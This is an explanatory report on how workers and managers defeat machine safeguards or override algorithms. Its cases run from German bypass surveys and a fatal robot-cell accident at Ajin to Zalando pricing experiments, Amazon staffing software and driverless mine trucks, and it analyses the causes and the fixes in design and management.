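Many supervisors knew about the defeated safeguards. Firms tolerated the practice in almost 60% of the 202 cases, and in 14% they expected operators to work that way. Most operators (83%) saw a benefit for the firm, and 10% reported strong pressure from colleagues. In 19 cases, the manufacturer's own service or installation staff had shown the firm that the safeguard could be defeated. An operator in such a workplace has little reason to think the safeguard matters.

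According to the same report, operators cleared faults in the flow of work themselves in 94% of cases, although only 36% had training for it. About 30% sometimes concealed a fault and dealt with it on their own. Firms that count every stoppage against the operator probably encourage this, and they lose information about which machines need repair.

### What a newer survey adds

Between 2020 and 2022 the insurers' research institute questioned 839 people, mostly safety professionals, about machines in all industries. DGUV's *Current figures on the defeating of safeguards*, published in 2024, reports their average estimate that safeguards were defeated on 27.2% of machines, permanently on 10% and temporarily on 17.2%. In wood and metalworking the estimate was 39.6%.

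The older figure of 37% is a share of protective devices, while the newer figure of 27% is a share of machines, so the figures don't establish a fall overall or a small rise in metalworking. If ten machines have four devices each, and four machines have one defeated device, 40% of the machines are affected but only 10% of the devices. The metalworking figure could therefore be consistent with a large improvement since 2006 or with none. Most respondents (57.3%) thought that fewer machines were affected than ten years earlier, and 18.5% thought that more were.

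The jobs during which people defeated safeguards had hardly changed. Respondents most often named troubleshooting and clearing faults (63.3%), followed by setting up (52.1%) and repair (51.1%). People defeated movable guards much more often than light barriers and similar devices, which they find less of a hindrance.

In the newer survey, 50.7% of respondents knew of a case where a superior knew about a defeated safeguard. Respondents whose managers tolerated the practice estimated that it affected 33% of machines, compared with 22.9% elsewhere. Of this group, 36.8% reported an accident caused by a defeated safeguard, compared with 17.9% of other respondents.

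DGUV takes this as evidence that managers have a huge influence. They surely have some, but the comparison can't show how much. Small firms tolerated the practice more and also had more affected machines, perhaps because they have older equipment or fewer safety staff. A superior can also be aware of a defeated safeguard only if one exists, so the first group was bound to look worse.

EUROGIP's *GERMANY* (2022), a French summary of the survey, puts the resulting injuries at about 10,000 a year. This figure also calls for caution, because respondents reported only whether their firms had ever had such an accident.

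### A death in a robot cell

Regina Elsea was 20 and had worked for about three months at Ajin's plant in Cusseta, Alabama, which made parts for Hyundai and Kia. She got the job through a staffing agency. On 18 June 2016, a sensor fault stopped a machine in a robot cell on the dashboard line, and she went in to help clear it. A robot started up, and its arm crushed her against another machine. She died the next morning.

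The original stoppage came from a sensor meant to detect parts rather than people, so it was not a protective stop. It still affected the team the same way, because the line produced nothing until somebody cleared the fault.

According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Auto-Parts Manufacturing Company Sentenced in Worker Death Case*, a security camera recorded workers on the line entering cells without lockout at least five times in the 15 minutes before the accident. Supervisors were present each time and did nothing to stop or reprimand them. Twice, the supervisors themselves entered without lockout.

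The judge's ruling describes the last moments using the camera's timestamps. An assembly manager and several others gathered at the faulty cell and entered through the front gate without fitting locks. A supervisor followed within a minute. Elsea entered about half a minute later, and the robot hit her while she was standing a foot and a half from her supervisor.

Ajin's managers had known about the problem for almost two years. In October 2014 the general manager for human resources warned in an email that employees were skipping lockout and that some managers condoned it. The safety manager called it an ongoing issue in November 2015 and wrote in May 2016, six weeks before the accident, that nobody was strictly enforcing compliance.

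An inspection in March 2016 had not detected the skipped lockouts. An officer from the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal workplace safety agency, walked round the plant with the plant manager and the senior safety manager. He found unguarded welding machines but saw nobody skip a lockout. People may behave differently when an inspector is watching, and a skipped lockout leaves no evidence afterwards.

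Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *USA* (2017), which summarises a Bloomberg investigation, says the robots often malfunctioned, maintenance staff were slow to come, and Elsea's team rarely met its high quota. Southern Poverty Law Center's *Weekend Readings* (2017) quotes a colleague, Amber Meadows, who told Bloomberg that "we were always trying to make our numbers".

In that account, Elsea picked up a screwdriver and tried to clear the fault herself after maintenance failed to appear. But the camera footage shows that Elsea, a new worker, was doing what the manager and supervisor had just done in front of her, so individual impatience is a poor explanation.

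In 2020 Ajin pleaded guilty to a wilful violation of the lockout standard. The court fined the company $500,000, the legal maximum, and ordered it to pay $1 million in restitution to Elsea's estate. It also sentenced Ajin to three years' probation, with terms that included weekly lockout inspections and an outside auditor.

The civil case took longer. OSHA proposed penalties of about $2.5 million against Ajin in December 2016, and Ajin contested them. In February 2023 the judge upheld most of the citations, dismissed some and downgraded five on machine guarding from wilful to serious. OSHA's *Administrative law judge affirms citations; Alabama automotive parts supplier to pay $1.3M* (2023) puts the final penalties at more than $1.3 million.

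Kurt Petermeyer, OSHA's regional administrator, said that the employer "took shortcuts to minimize downtime and maintain production". David Michaels, who ran OSHA in 2016, said in the U.S. Department of Labor's *Alabama auto parts supplier to Kia and Hyundai, staffing agencies face $2.5M* that Hyundai and Kia's on-demand targets often forced suppliers' staff to work six or even seven days a week. He had travelled to Korea in 2015 to warn the carmakers' top managers that their production policies were endangering these workers.

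The evidence for this motive is weaker than the evidence for the violation. In the admissions the judge quotes, Ajin says it knew about the skipped lockouts and failed to stop them, but it does not mention targets. The link to production comes from officials' statements and from workers' accounts in the press. These are consistent with each other, but habit could also explain why people left their locks off, especially after supervisors had allowed it for two years.

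### A plant where managers had bypassed the safeguards

OSHA found a more direct case in 2015 at another car-parts plant, which it has not named. Jose Gonzalez, an OSHA official in Mobile, Alabama, described the inspection in a 2018 conference talk, reported in Safety News Alert's *OSHA case study*. An employee's complaints had included the lack of lockout and the danger of robots striking people in the cells. OSHA had already inspected the plant seven times in four years.

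The robots were supposed to stop when anyone opened the cell, but management had bypassed the safety devices and the lockout procedure. Employees went in to clear jams while the machinery was still moving, before the robot delivered the next part. They said the firm had specifically shown them how to work this way. A robot had struck one employee and bruised their arm.

The evidence of production pressure is more direct here. Employees, the plant manager and the safety manager all told Gonzalez that workers bypassed the safeguards to meet deadlines. The deadlines came from the assembly plant that the firm supplied, which kept few of the parts in stock, so a jam of a few minutes at the supplier could hold up a much larger factory.

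At Ajin, the known failure was that supervisors let people skip a procedure. At the unnamed plant, managers had decided to remove the protection for everyone who entered a cell, and a careful worker could not restore it alone. A rule telling operators to respect safeguards would not have applied to the people responsible.

OSHA fined the plant $181,000. Gonzalez said the case also led the carmaker's chief executive to meet OSHA's leaders. The carmaker then required each supplier to have a safety professional on site and accept outside audits. In Rasmussen's terms, the pressure towards the boundary came from outside the plant, so involving the customer made sense. According to Gonzalez, injuries and deaths at such suppliers fell after agreements like this, but Safety News Alert gives no figures.

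### Removing the reason to defeat a safeguard

Firms can punish people who defeat safeguards, or they can make the safeguards harder to defeat. Ralf Apfeld, who worked on the German study, argues in KANBrief's *Machine safety* (2012) that designers should first remove the reason for defeating a safeguard, then make defeating it difficult, and finally have the machine's controller check for signs of it. If workers can't do a necessary job with the safeguard on, a tougher switch makes it harder to defeat but leaves them with the same reason to try.

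On Ajin's line, workers could wipe some sensors from the front of the cell without going fully inside, and a light curtain there protected them from the robot. The sensor that Elsea was trying to clear was out of reach from the front, and no light curtain protected anyone working on it. A designer who expected dust to settle there could have moved the sensor or found a way to clean it from outside.

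Other jobs may need an extra operating mode. A setter who needs to watch the tool closely could run the machine slowly with the guard open, while holding down a control that stops the machine when released. This gives up some protection, but only for a limited purpose. It works only if the mode is too slow to be worth using for normal production.

The German institute developed an assessment matrix to find the jobs that need such changes. ISO 14119, the international standard on interlocks for guards, includes a similar one. An assessor checks whether a worker can do each task on a machine with the safeguard working, and records what the worker would gain by defeating it, such as speed, a better view or less physical effort. DGUV's *Prevent the defeating of safeguards* now offers a web version and says firms should treat a machine with a high incentive to defeat its safeguards as unsafe and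 not operate it.

Haghighi, Jocelyn and Chinniah built a longer tool on the same idea and tested it in *Testing and Improving an ISO 14119-Inspired Tool to Prevent Bypassing Safeguards*. The tool lists 72 possible incentives under ergonomics, productivity, behaviour, the machine or safeguard, and the company's climate. For each task and safeguard, the assessor records whether people already bypass the safeguard, then rates each incentive's effect as none, slight or significant. A spreadsheet then calculates the probability of bypassing.

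| Result | Is the safeguard bypassed now? | Incentives |
|---|---|---|
| High | Yes | At least half of those present have a significant effect |
| Significant | Yes | Fewer than half have a significant effect |
| Moderate | No | At least one is present |
| Low | No | None |

In the invented example of the dusty sensor, an assessor might find four incentives to skip the gate lock: using it takes time, slows production and adds work, and skipping it has become a habit. If the lost time and slower production have a significant effect and the other two a slight one, half of the incentives are significant. The score is then high if people already skip the lock, and moderate if they don't.

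Under this scoring, a safeguard that nobody has bypassed cannot score above moderate, however many reasons people have to bypass it. In the trial, a light curtain on a press had 40 incentives to bypass it and scored moderate, while a fixed guard on a coating machine had two incentives and scored higher because people were already bypassing it. The tool can help a firm decide what to repair first, but it is less useful for predicting whether people will bypass the safeguards on a new machine.

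Five safety practitioners at four companies applied it to 37 activities on 18 machines. In 20 of the 46 combinations of task and safeguard they assessed, people were already bypassing the safeguard. Bypassing made the work easier in 18 of those 20. In 17, workers had to remove the safeguard to do the job at all, because the machine had no suitable mode. Saving time and a lack of commitment from managers each appeared in 11, and the risk of losing money on a late order appeared in 10.

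Productivity pressure was common, but the most common problems would probably have remained without it. A worker can't adjust a machine through a fixed guard, however much time they have. But eight of the 20 cases came from one pulp and paper firm, so the ranking of problems might be different elsewhere.

None of the 46 entries included false alarms, although the tool lists them and Parasuraman and Riley consider them a common cause of disuse. This is probably because most of the safeguards in the trial were fences, fixed guards and interlocked doors, which don't have to detect whether a person is in danger.

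Safety professionals favour intelligent safeguards, such as cameras that can tell people from machinery. In the newer German survey, 72.4% chose them as a way to prevent safeguards from being defeated. A camera that stops the machine only when someone is at risk would spare workers the trouble of opening and closing a guard. But it will sometimes be wrong, so a firm could replace a guard that is always a slight nuisance with one that sometimes stops production for no visible reason.

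All four companies thought the tool's probability levels were accurate, but one found the tool hard to use and another thought it unsuitable for estimating the probability of bypassing. Haghighi and colleagues point out that safety staff who assess a machine alone may give subjective answers because they do not operate it, and they recommend involving operators and managers. The trial tested whether practitioners found the tool workable, but not whether using it reduces bypassing.

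### What the newer rules ask of designers

The EU's older Machinery Directive already required manufacturers to consider reasonably foreseeable misuse as well as the intended use. KANBrief concludes that if a protective device hinders the work, the manufacturer can foresee that people will defeat it.

The EU Machinery Regulation 2023/1230 replaces the directive from January 2027. Manufacturers must still consider foreseeable misuse and make guards that are not easy to bypass. If a machine has some autonomy and its behaviour can change through learning after it leaves the factory, the manufacturer's risk assessment must also cover the hazards that this foreseeably creates.

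Under the regulation, an autonomous mobile machine's supervisory function may let a remote supervisor stop or start the machine, or move it to a safe position, but only when the supervisor can see the machine and its working area, directly or indirectly, and the protective devices are working. A remote supervisor should therefore be unable to use this function to keep a machine running with its protection switched off.

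ISO 10218, the international safety standard for industrial robots, came out in a new edition in 2025. One part is for robot manufacturers and the other is for firms that build robots into cells and other applications. The new edition includes guidance on robots that share a workspace with people, which ISO had previously published separately. It uses the same approach to risk assessment, which includes foreseeable misuse, so a firm that designs a welding cell should expect that dust will collect on the sensors and that people will want to go in and wipe it off.

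These rules can change machine design more easily than production management. The EU regulation governs machines as manufacturers sell them, but the employer still decides the quota, the number of maintenance staff and the stock of spare parts. A well-designed cell would have given Ajin's workers less reason to go inside, but maintenance would not have arrived at the line any sooner.

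## Warehouses and shops where staff depart from the algorithm

Warehouse and shop software mostly gives instructions, such as which box to use, what price to charge or how many people to put on the packing line. Staff override it by doing something else. A bad override usually costs money and rarely injures anyone, so firms can run experiments that would be reckless with a robot cell, such as randomly choosing which overrides to allow and measuring the results.

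### Packers who switch to a larger box

Warehouse workers at the Chinese online retailer Alibaba follow an algorithm's instructions on which items to pack in which box, and in what order, to leave as little empty space as possible. In *Predicting human discretion to adjust algorithmic prescription*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2022) found that workers departed from these instructions for 5.8% of packages, and that doing so slowed packing.

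They distinguish two kinds of departure. In an information deviation, the worker has a better solution because they know something the algorithm doesn't. For example, a packer may see that a padded coat squashes flat and fits a smaller box than its listed dimensions suggest. In a complexity deviation, the worker can't or won't follow the instruction exactly. For example, a packer may take a larger box to avoid working out how to fit seven items into one with almost no spare room.

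A packing record doesn't show why a worker departed from the algorithm, but the two kinds of departure should leave different patterns. Workers who know better should sometimes choose a smaller box and finish at least as quickly as colleagues who follow the instruction. Workers avoiding a difficult arrangement should mostly choose a larger box, especially for awkward orders. In an earlier abstract of the same paper, Van Mieghem, Sun and colleagues (2022) report that workers typically switched to a larger box, which also used more material. This pattern and the longer packing times suggest that complexity deviations were common, although a larger box can also be the right choice if an item's listed dimensions are wrong.

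A larger box is easier to pack but can take longer overall if the worker tries the recommended one first. Suppose, with invented numbers, that packing the recommended box takes 60 seconds and packing a larger one takes 50. A worker who goes straight to the larger box saves 10 seconds. But a worker who struggles with the small box for 20 seconds, spends 10 seconds fetching a larger one and then packs it in 50 takes 80 seconds in total. Switching may still be sensible at that point, since the items might never fit in the small box.

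The researchers used machine learning to predict which packages workers were likely to move to a larger box, and their new algorithm adjusted the instructions for those packages in advance. They tested it for two weeks in 2018, with 757 workers and 782,360 packages, by randomly assigning orders to the new algorithm or Alibaba's original one. Random assignment makes it unlikely that easier orders or faster packers explain any difference in results.

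For the targeted packages, the rate of switching to larger boxes fell from 29.5% to 23.8%, and average packing time fell by 4.5%. The avoided switches probably don't explain the whole saving. With 5.7 fewer switches per 100 packages, each avoided switch would have had to save about four-fifths of the average packing time. More likely, the new instructions also sped up packing for workers who would have stuck with the original box.

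If this saving comes from recommending larger boxes, it also adds costs, because some of those workers would have managed with a smaller one. Whether the firm gains overall depends on what it pays for labour, cardboard and shipping. The experiment varied the algorithm but not the workload, so it can't show whether packers switch more often when they are rushed.

Packers in Alibaba's trial could override the algorithm's instructions. According to Olin Business School's *New algorithm predicts and adjusts to human decision-making* (2020), the researchers favoured "always empowering human judgment, oversight and discretion" and did not want autonomous automation. Departures gave them data on where the instructions were hard to follow.

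### Managers who mark down prices

Zalando, a European fashion retailer with more than 50 million customers, tested blocking managers' overrides of its pricing algorithm. *Human-Machine Interactions in Pricing* (Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues, 2024), written by three Zalando employees and an outside economist, reports two experiments in which managers proposed prices but the company quietly kept the algorithm's prices for some products.

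Zalando's algorithm sets discounts between 0% and 70%. Each week, it forecasts demand for every product in every country at 15 possible discount levels, then chooses the levels that should give the most profit while meeting a revenue target. Limits on its choices, such as a maximum weekly price change, guard against forecast uncertainty.

Category managers, who specialise in one part of the range, can then replace the algorithm's discount with a larger one. Pricing managers approve these changes in batches that can contain thousands of products, and check only whether the overall discount fits the country's constraints. During the period Huelden and colleagues studied, overrides accounted for about 7% of daily prices, 15% of revenue and 7% of profit.

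Category managers may notice a new fashion before it appears in the sales data, but they always propose the same discount in every country. If the algorithm would take 10% off a coat in Finland and 40% off in Spain, a manager who sets 40% everywhere gives up revenue in Finland. Huelden and colleagues attribute this uniformity partly to scale, since the average product category contains about 39,000 products, too many for managers to price separately in each country.

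The first experiment lasted 15 days and covered 32,897 products in 12 countries. To limit the risk to the business, the researchers included only the half of the overrides that looked least promising. They ranked each override by comparing the predicted profit margin at the manager's price with the margin at the algorithm's. They then randomly assigned products in groups of similar items, so that shoppers would be less likely to switch between a product whose discount was blocked and a close substitute whose discount was not. The managers didn't know about the experiment, so they could not change their proposals in response.

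The second experiment lasted 13 days and covered about 650,000 products in eight countries. It blocked every override in the treatment group, whatever its predicted quality. Managers had approved overrides for about 7% of product-country combinations. The table shows the effect of blocking.

| | First experiment: least promising half of overrides | Second experiment: products with overrides | Second experiment: all products |
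|---|---|---|---|
| Price | +30% | about +14% | slight fall |
| Sales | −65% | −39% | slight fall |
| Revenue | −60% | −38% | no significant change |
| Profit | +237% | no significant change | no significant change |

The 237% rise in profit is less dramatic than it looks because the total it was measured against was probably small. Without the block, one half of the products in the first experiment would have made a profit and the other half a loss, so even a moderate gain would be a large percentage of the total.

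In the second experiment, the researchers split the overrides by predicted quality. Blocking the better half reduced profit. Blocking the worse half appeared to raise it, as in the first experiment, but the increase was not statistically significant, perhaps because it involved too few products. The effect of blocking on profit was about 43 percentage points lower for the better half than for the worse half.

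Both experiments ended within about two weeks, too soon to measure effects later in the season. Managers often discount a product because too much of it is in stock. If blocking the discount cuts sales by 65%, the unsold items stay in the warehouse, and Zalando may have to sell them even more cheaply later. Profit over two weeks could therefore overstate the benefit of blocking. However, this wouldn't explain why blocking the better half of overrides did harm.

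Huelden and colleagues suggest that the good overrides helped because managers could go beyond the algorithm's cautious limits. A manager who knows that a style has gone out of fashion, for example, has good reason to cut the price faster than those limits allow. In a bad override, the manager exceeds the same limits without such knowledge. Zalando could therefore use the predicted margin to decide which overrides to allow.

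If the filter's prediction depends on the same sales data as the algorithm's price, it will undervalue a manager who has spotted something missing from the data. In the experiments, the ranking worked on average, which is enough for pricing thousands of coats but would be less acceptable if each mistake could hurt someone.

### Shops that order at the wrong time

Managers who order stock for shops seem to override the system most often in cases where doing so helps least. *The Value of Auto-Replenishment*, a field experiment described by the Bauer Human-Centered AI Lab, examined store managers whose system recommended when to order and how much. The managers repeatedly postponed recommended orders and rushed to place orders the system had not recommended. When they followed a recommendation to order, they tended to increase the quantity.

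The managers complied least when the algorithm was most precise, and were more likely to when it was least precise and their own judgement would have been most valuable. The researchers call this the compliance trap. They think managers follow the algorithm when demand is unstable and hard to forecast, and trust themselves when the task seems easy.

For example, when a shop sells about 200 cartons of milk every day, the algorithm has plenty of regular data, but the manager has seen the same pattern and may feel no need for advice. During a heatwave, the algorithm has less relevant history and the manager might know about a nearby festival, but the decision feels difficult and the recommendation looks reassuring. In online experiments by Bogert and colleagues, people similarly relied more on algorithms as tasks became harder.

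Reliance here rises as the system's capability falls, which is worse than the poor resolution that Lee and See describe, in which trust hardly changes with capability. A firm that looked only at average compliance could miss the problem, because too much compliance in difficult weeks would cancel out too little in easy ones. It would do better to compare overrides with the system's recent forecasting errors for each product.

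A packer who wrongly switches to a larger box loses time repacking straight away. A manager who orders too much avoids the immediate embarrassment of an empty shelf, and the spoiled or unsold stock appears only later. If the firm judges managers mainly on empty shelves, over-ordering may be sensible for them even when they believe the forecast.

### Amazon's staffing software

Amazon has been testing software that recommends where warehouse managers should put their staff. Business Insider reported in July 2026, based on internal documents and Slack messages, that some managers were ignoring it or asking engineers to turn it off. IT之家's *亚马逊仓库自动化遇阻* (2026), a Chinese summary of that report, describes three connected systems. DOPLERS calculates how many people each part of a warehouse needs, Full Facility Load Balancing recommends moving workers between areas, and Right Link Station automatically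 records when support staff check in.

The load-balancing tool rechecks staffing about every three minutes, according to Shopifreaks' *Amazon is testing software that automatically reshuffles warehouse workers in real time* (2026). Internal documents projected savings of nearly 7 million hours of labour and $193 million a year. Amazon says both figures are inaccurate and come from hypothetical models.

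Some managers overrode individual decisions by keeping people in their own areas after the software recommended moving them. Others asked for a way to disable the automatic staffing controls. Soon after Amazon first tested enforcement, one warehouse manager asked the engineers to turn it off immediately and promised to explain later. Within minutes, a product manager agreed to disable it temporarily.

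Some managers thought that the software overreacted to short dips in the number of packages. In a hypothetical example, a delivery is ten minutes late and four packers have nothing to do, which wastes 40 minutes of labour if they stay where they are. If the software sends them to an area four minutes' walk away, each can work there for only two minutes before walking back. The move recovers at most 8 minutes of labour, and packages start to pile up if the software recalls the packers late.

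Managers also complained that the software took workers away from urgent areas and stopped managers from reassigning idle staff. Workers could not take on new tasks while systems were synchronising. One manager blamed the automatic staffing changes for packages circulating repeatedly through the warehouse, and wanted the system turned off until engineers had fixed it. Disabling it could have increased throughput in that case.

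Another manager asked whether the software understood that Henry, who was tall and heavy, was much better at "chasing" than Henrietta, who was 67 and very small. An algorithm may lack this kind of local knowledge. Leaving such decisions to managers also carries a risk, because a supervisor who assigns work by age and build may be relying on a stereotype instead of what each person can do.

Some managers probably overrode the software to improve their own figures. Messages showed that some wanted extra people in their areas to keep up productivity, or because they thought the work needed more staff than the software recommended. Sending two packers elsewhere might help the warehouse as a whole but make the packing manager miss a target. In internal documents, Amazon acknowledged overstaffing at some warehouses, "hidden" hours created by editing time records, and the use of loopholes to get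 round the rules.

Mismatches between records and the work people do are a wider problem at Amazon. *Fulfillment of the Work Games* (Cheon and Erickson, 2025), a two-year ethnographic study of its warehouses, found a gap between tracked and actual labour that people there had to reconcile. If managers edit the records to protect their staffing levels, the algorithm gets worse data for its next recommendation, and its mistakes then give managers another reason to override it.

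Amazon's documents treated the overrides mainly as a reason for stricter control. Shopifreaks' *Amazon warehouse managers don't like an algorithm dictating their jobs* (2026) quotes one planning document that called enforcement "our highest-leverage mechanism" and described "hard enforcement" as the end goal for 2026. The company planned to track manual changes more closely and limit how far managers could depart from the recommendations, and it counted fewer manual staffing interventions as one measure of success.

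Amazon told Business Insider that the premise of the story was wrong. It said it was testing the technology at a few US sites, and that managers still made the final staffing decisions, with better information from the software. According to El HuffPost's *Apágalo ahora y te lo explico*, the company also said the documents came from an early stage and did not reflect how the system now worked. It described the Slack channel as a place where a few managers gave feedback on a pilot, and said the problems were neither widespread nor persistent.

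Some of this is hard to reconcile with the planning documents. Managers may well have the final say during a pilot, but hard enforcement would take away at least some of that authority. Amazon is right, however, that messages from a feedback channel can't establish how common the problems are, because people use such channels to report faults and the published accounts don't give the number of recommendations that managers accepted without complaint.

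### Whether managers should keep their discretion

The best argument for enforcement is that a manager sees one part of a warehouse, while the software can compare staffing across all of it. If every manager keeps two spare workers in case of a rush, the warehouse has many idle people and is still short-staffed somewhere. A manager who gives up staff voluntarily may lose out to one who doesn't, and a rule that applies to everyone removes that disadvantage.

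Amazon also argued that it cannot meaningfully measure an algorithm's accuracy without enforcing its recommendations. The company has a point, because when a manager rejects a recommendation, nobody sees what following it would have achieved. BGR's *Amazon's AI Warehouses Are Struggling With A Real Human Problem* suggests that the lack of guardrails may have hurt the system's introduction.

But a company can measure accuracy by enforcing only some recommendations, chosen at random. Zalando blocked some overrides and allowed others, then compared them to learn which lost money and which made money. If Amazon enforced every recommendation permanently, it could no longer tell when a manager's alternative would have been better. It could instead enforce the recommendations on randomly chosen shifts and compare throughput, late packages and injuries with those on other shifts.

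The number of manual interventions is a poor measure of success because it falls both when the software improves and when managers lose the ability to correct it. Alibaba's researchers counted deviations but also measured packing time, so they could check whether fewer deviations made the work faster.

Removing discretion also means that a fault in shared software can affect many areas at once, whereas a manager's bad staffing decision affects only one. During Amazon's first test of enforcement, a manager could ask for enforcement to be switched off and get an answer within minutes. That option becomes more valuable as more warehouses use the same system, and it needs to remain available even if the company restricts everyday changes.

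If Amazon holds managers accountable for late packages but decides where their staff work, the managers may take the blame for decisions they could not change. They would then have a strong reason to look for loopholes or edit records, which would make their overrides harder to see. Firms that take away a manager's control over staffing should also change the targets that depend on it.

The experiments support limiting particular kinds of override rather than removing discretion altogether. Zalando's managers did worst with overrides that a forecast had already marked as unpromising, and the store managers did worst when the algorithm was precise. Both firms could restrict overrides in those cases and still let staff act on knowledge the system lacks. Amazon's staffing decisions may be harder to sort this way, because conditions change within minutes and a manager's information might be out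 of date by the time anyone reviews it.

### Mobile robots that stop for people

Warehouses also use robots that carry goods or whole shelves across the floor, and a person's presence among them can be enough to reduce throughput. Fortune (2019) described an Amazon warehouse in Connecticut where shelf-carrying robots moved behind a chain-link fence and a worker, Amanda Taillon, had to go inside. It reported injuries, and the stress and unease of working close to half-ton autonomous machines.

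At another Amazon warehouse, in Kent, a technician who clears obstructions from the floor wears a green vest that signals nearby robots to stop. Warehouse Automation's *How Amazon robots continuously get smarter* quotes him as saying, "I have to make sure that these robots are always moving", but the robots around him stand still while he works. If he is under pressure to keep up throughput, he has a reason to hurry or to put off clearing a small obstruction.

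Robots that share aisles with people commonly use laser scanners to detect them. The robot slows down when a person enters an outer zone and stops when a person enters an inner zone. The inner zone must be at least as long as the robot's stopping distance. If the robot travels at speed *v*, takes time *t* to react and then brakes at a constant rate *a*, that distance is *vt* + *v*²/(2*a*).

In an invented example, a robot that travels at 2 metres per second, reacts in 0.3 seconds and brakes at 2 metres per second squared needs 1.6 metres to stop. At half the speed, it needs only 0.55 metres, so it can pass closer to people without stopping. A real design would need a larger zone at both speeds to allow for people walking towards the robot and for scanner errors.

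Robots with a higher speed limit don't always deliver goods sooner. Over a 40-metre aisle, the faster robot takes 20 seconds and the slower one 40. If each stop adds 10 seconds, the faster robot loses its advantage once it makes two more stops per trip than the slower one. In a busy aisle, slowing the robots down could increase throughput and make them less annoying to the people working there.

A manager who wants fewer stops may be more tempted to desensitise the robot by shrinking its zone without lowering its speed. If an engineer cuts the faster robot's zone from 1.6 metres to 1 metre, the robot travels 0.6 metres before it begins to brake and has only 0.4 metres left in which to stop. It would hit a stationary person at about 1.5 metres per second, roughly three-quarters of its original speed. On most days, nobody would step that close in front of it, and the aisle would seem to run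 better.

Staff can also override these robots one at a time, by pressing restart, steering them by hand or pushing an obstacle aside. No published study appears to have counted how often they do so while working to a quota. Alibaba could calculate its 5.8% because its records included both the instruction and the box the worker used. For robots, a firm would need to record what caused each stop, how long it lasted, who restarted the robot and whether that person checked the aisle first. It would also need to record the shift's targets and any changes to the detection zones, because stops could fall if the aisles were clearer or if the robots had become less sensitive to people.

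## Mine vehicles and search robots taken over by remote operators

In many mines, the person responsible for a driverless machine sits in a control room, sometimes hundreds of kilometres away, and cannot walk up to a stopped machine to see what is wrong with it, as warehouse staff usually can with a robot. These operators watch several machines through cameras and have to look away from the others to help one.

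### The cost of looking away

When a machine is slow or stuck, the operator can wait for it, help it by giving it a new point to head for, or drive it by remote control. Driving is often the quickest way to get that machine moving, but it takes all of the operator's attention. *Human-Robot Team Performance Compared to Full Robot Autonomy* (Robinson, Williams and colleagues, 2022) quotes an expert operator of search robots: "as soon as you have to grab the joystick, you can't do anything else".

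In an invented example, an operator oversees three machines and one gets stuck. It would free itself in 10 minutes, but the operator could drive it clear in 4. Each of the other two needs help once every 20 minutes on average and stands still until the operator helps. Those two lose about 45 seconds between them during the takeover, so driving the stuck machine saves more than 5 minutes of machine time. With eight other machines, the loss would be about 3 minutes, and the takeover would still save time unless several needed help at once.

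The lost time grows roughly with the square of the takeover's length, because in a longer takeover more machines have time to stop and each waits longer. In the three-machine example, the others lose only about 3 seconds during a one-minute takeover, so lost time alone is a weak argument against brief takeovers. This calculation assumes that an unwatched machine stops when something goes wrong. If it instead keeps moving towards a person, the risk of injury matters more than the lost time.

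### How mine machines stop and hand back control

Haight and Burgess-Limerick (2023) report in *Automation Experience with a Global Perspective* that the world's mines had 1,070 driverless haul trucks in 2022, 706 of them in Australia. They visited ten mines for a project funded by NIOSH, the US institute for workplace safety research. *Human Aspects of Automation and New Technology in Mining* (Burgess-Limerick, Horberry and colleagues, 2024) covers much of the same material for the Australian coal industry. The two reports share authors and many of the same incidents, so they are not independent evidence.

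The control system gives each truck permission to travel along a stretch of road, which drivers of other vehicles can see on a screen in their cabs. The truck brakes if another vehicle enters that stretch, its sensors detect an obstacle, it leaves its lane or it loses its network connection. It may then be in "exception" mode, with the brakes on, but it can set off again by itself once the cause has gone. The truck has to be in a different state, called "suspended", before anyone approaches it. A person can then climb into the cab and drive it manually.

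Some of these stops are false, and they can be dangerous. At Jimblebar, an iron ore mine in Western Australia, trucks could not distinguish tumbleweed from a road divider, and some slid out of their lanes when they suddenly detected an object. Controllers could reduce the risk on wet roads by setting lower speeds, but they relied on people in the pit to tell them when roads were wet.

Operators take control of underground loaders on every trip. They fill the bucket by remote control and then switch the loader to autonomous mode, and it drives to the dumping point, empties the bucket and returns. At the Northparkes mine in Australia, one person could run four loaders but found it too tiring, so crews settled on three. Operators take control of semi-autonomous bulldozers less often. They drive the first push in a strip of ground, called a slot, and the dozer repeats it until it has finished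 the job or made 12 passes.

Remote operators load less into each bucket than drivers in the cab do, but their loaders move more in total because they can keep working through blasting and shift changes. An operator who compares individual buckets could reasonably conclude that manual work is faster, although the mine produces less that way.

One mine went back to manual loaders before completing its automation project. Its main tunnel is a spiral with tight turns, and the semi-autonomous loaders stopped when they came too close to the walls. Human drivers forced their loaders round the bends and sometimes hit the walls. The automatic stops prevented this damage, which the drivers seem to have accepted as part of the job. Abandoning the system ended the delays from these stops but kept the drivers underground, exposed to dust, vibration and the risk of collision.

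At Northparkes, by contrast, loaders hit the walls while people were driving them remotely. The designers used the laser scanners already fitted for autonomous driving to warn the operator about nearby walls and, if necessary, apply the brakes. A remote operator can therefore take over the driving without losing the protective stop. The mine also cut the number of fault messages on the operators' screens, because operators had become so used to dismissing unimportant ones that at least one person had failed to react to a critical error.

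Researchers recently interviewed and watched loader operators in a mine's control room, where some ran one loader and others ran up to three. One operator felt more in control in manual mode. It was hard to see the road well enough from the control room to stop the tyres slipping, and the mine later added a rear camera. One operator thought the workload was much the same as in manual work, while another found it higher because it became hard to concentrate after long periods of monitoring.

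The same loaders often lost their Wi-Fi connection, which staff blamed on the servers, and the operators could not work consistently on those days. Remote operators need the network to take over a stopped loader, so if the connection does not return, somebody may have to go to the machine in person.

### People who board or restart stopped trucks

In December 2019, two driverless trucks at an open pit in Western Australia lost communication, and two workers went to move them. The trucks were in exception mode, and nobody had suspended them. When somebody deactivated the light vehicles nearby, the safety zone around them disappeared and the trucks returned to autonomous mode. One truck moved forward as a worker entered the cab, and the worker braked and switched it to manual mode. The other sounded its horn and set off just as the second worker was about to board, and the worker stepped out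 of the way.

The state regulator found that the workers had not noticed the lights showing which mode the trucks were in. It also cited poor understanding of the modes and staff's ability to override functions designed as critical safety controls. Earlier communication faults might have made the workers less alert to the danger. Repeated stops can tempt people to switch off the protection, but here they may instead have taught people to assume that a stopped truck was broken.

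Driving a stopped truck manually can also leave the system without the truck's current position. In October 2018 a truck stopped on a ramp, leaving one lane open. A worker started it manually and drove into the path of a second truck, which hit it. The first truck took some time after restarting to begin broadcasting its position, and the cab had no indicator to alert the driver to the delay. Haight and Burgess-Limerick point out that every component worked as its designers intended.

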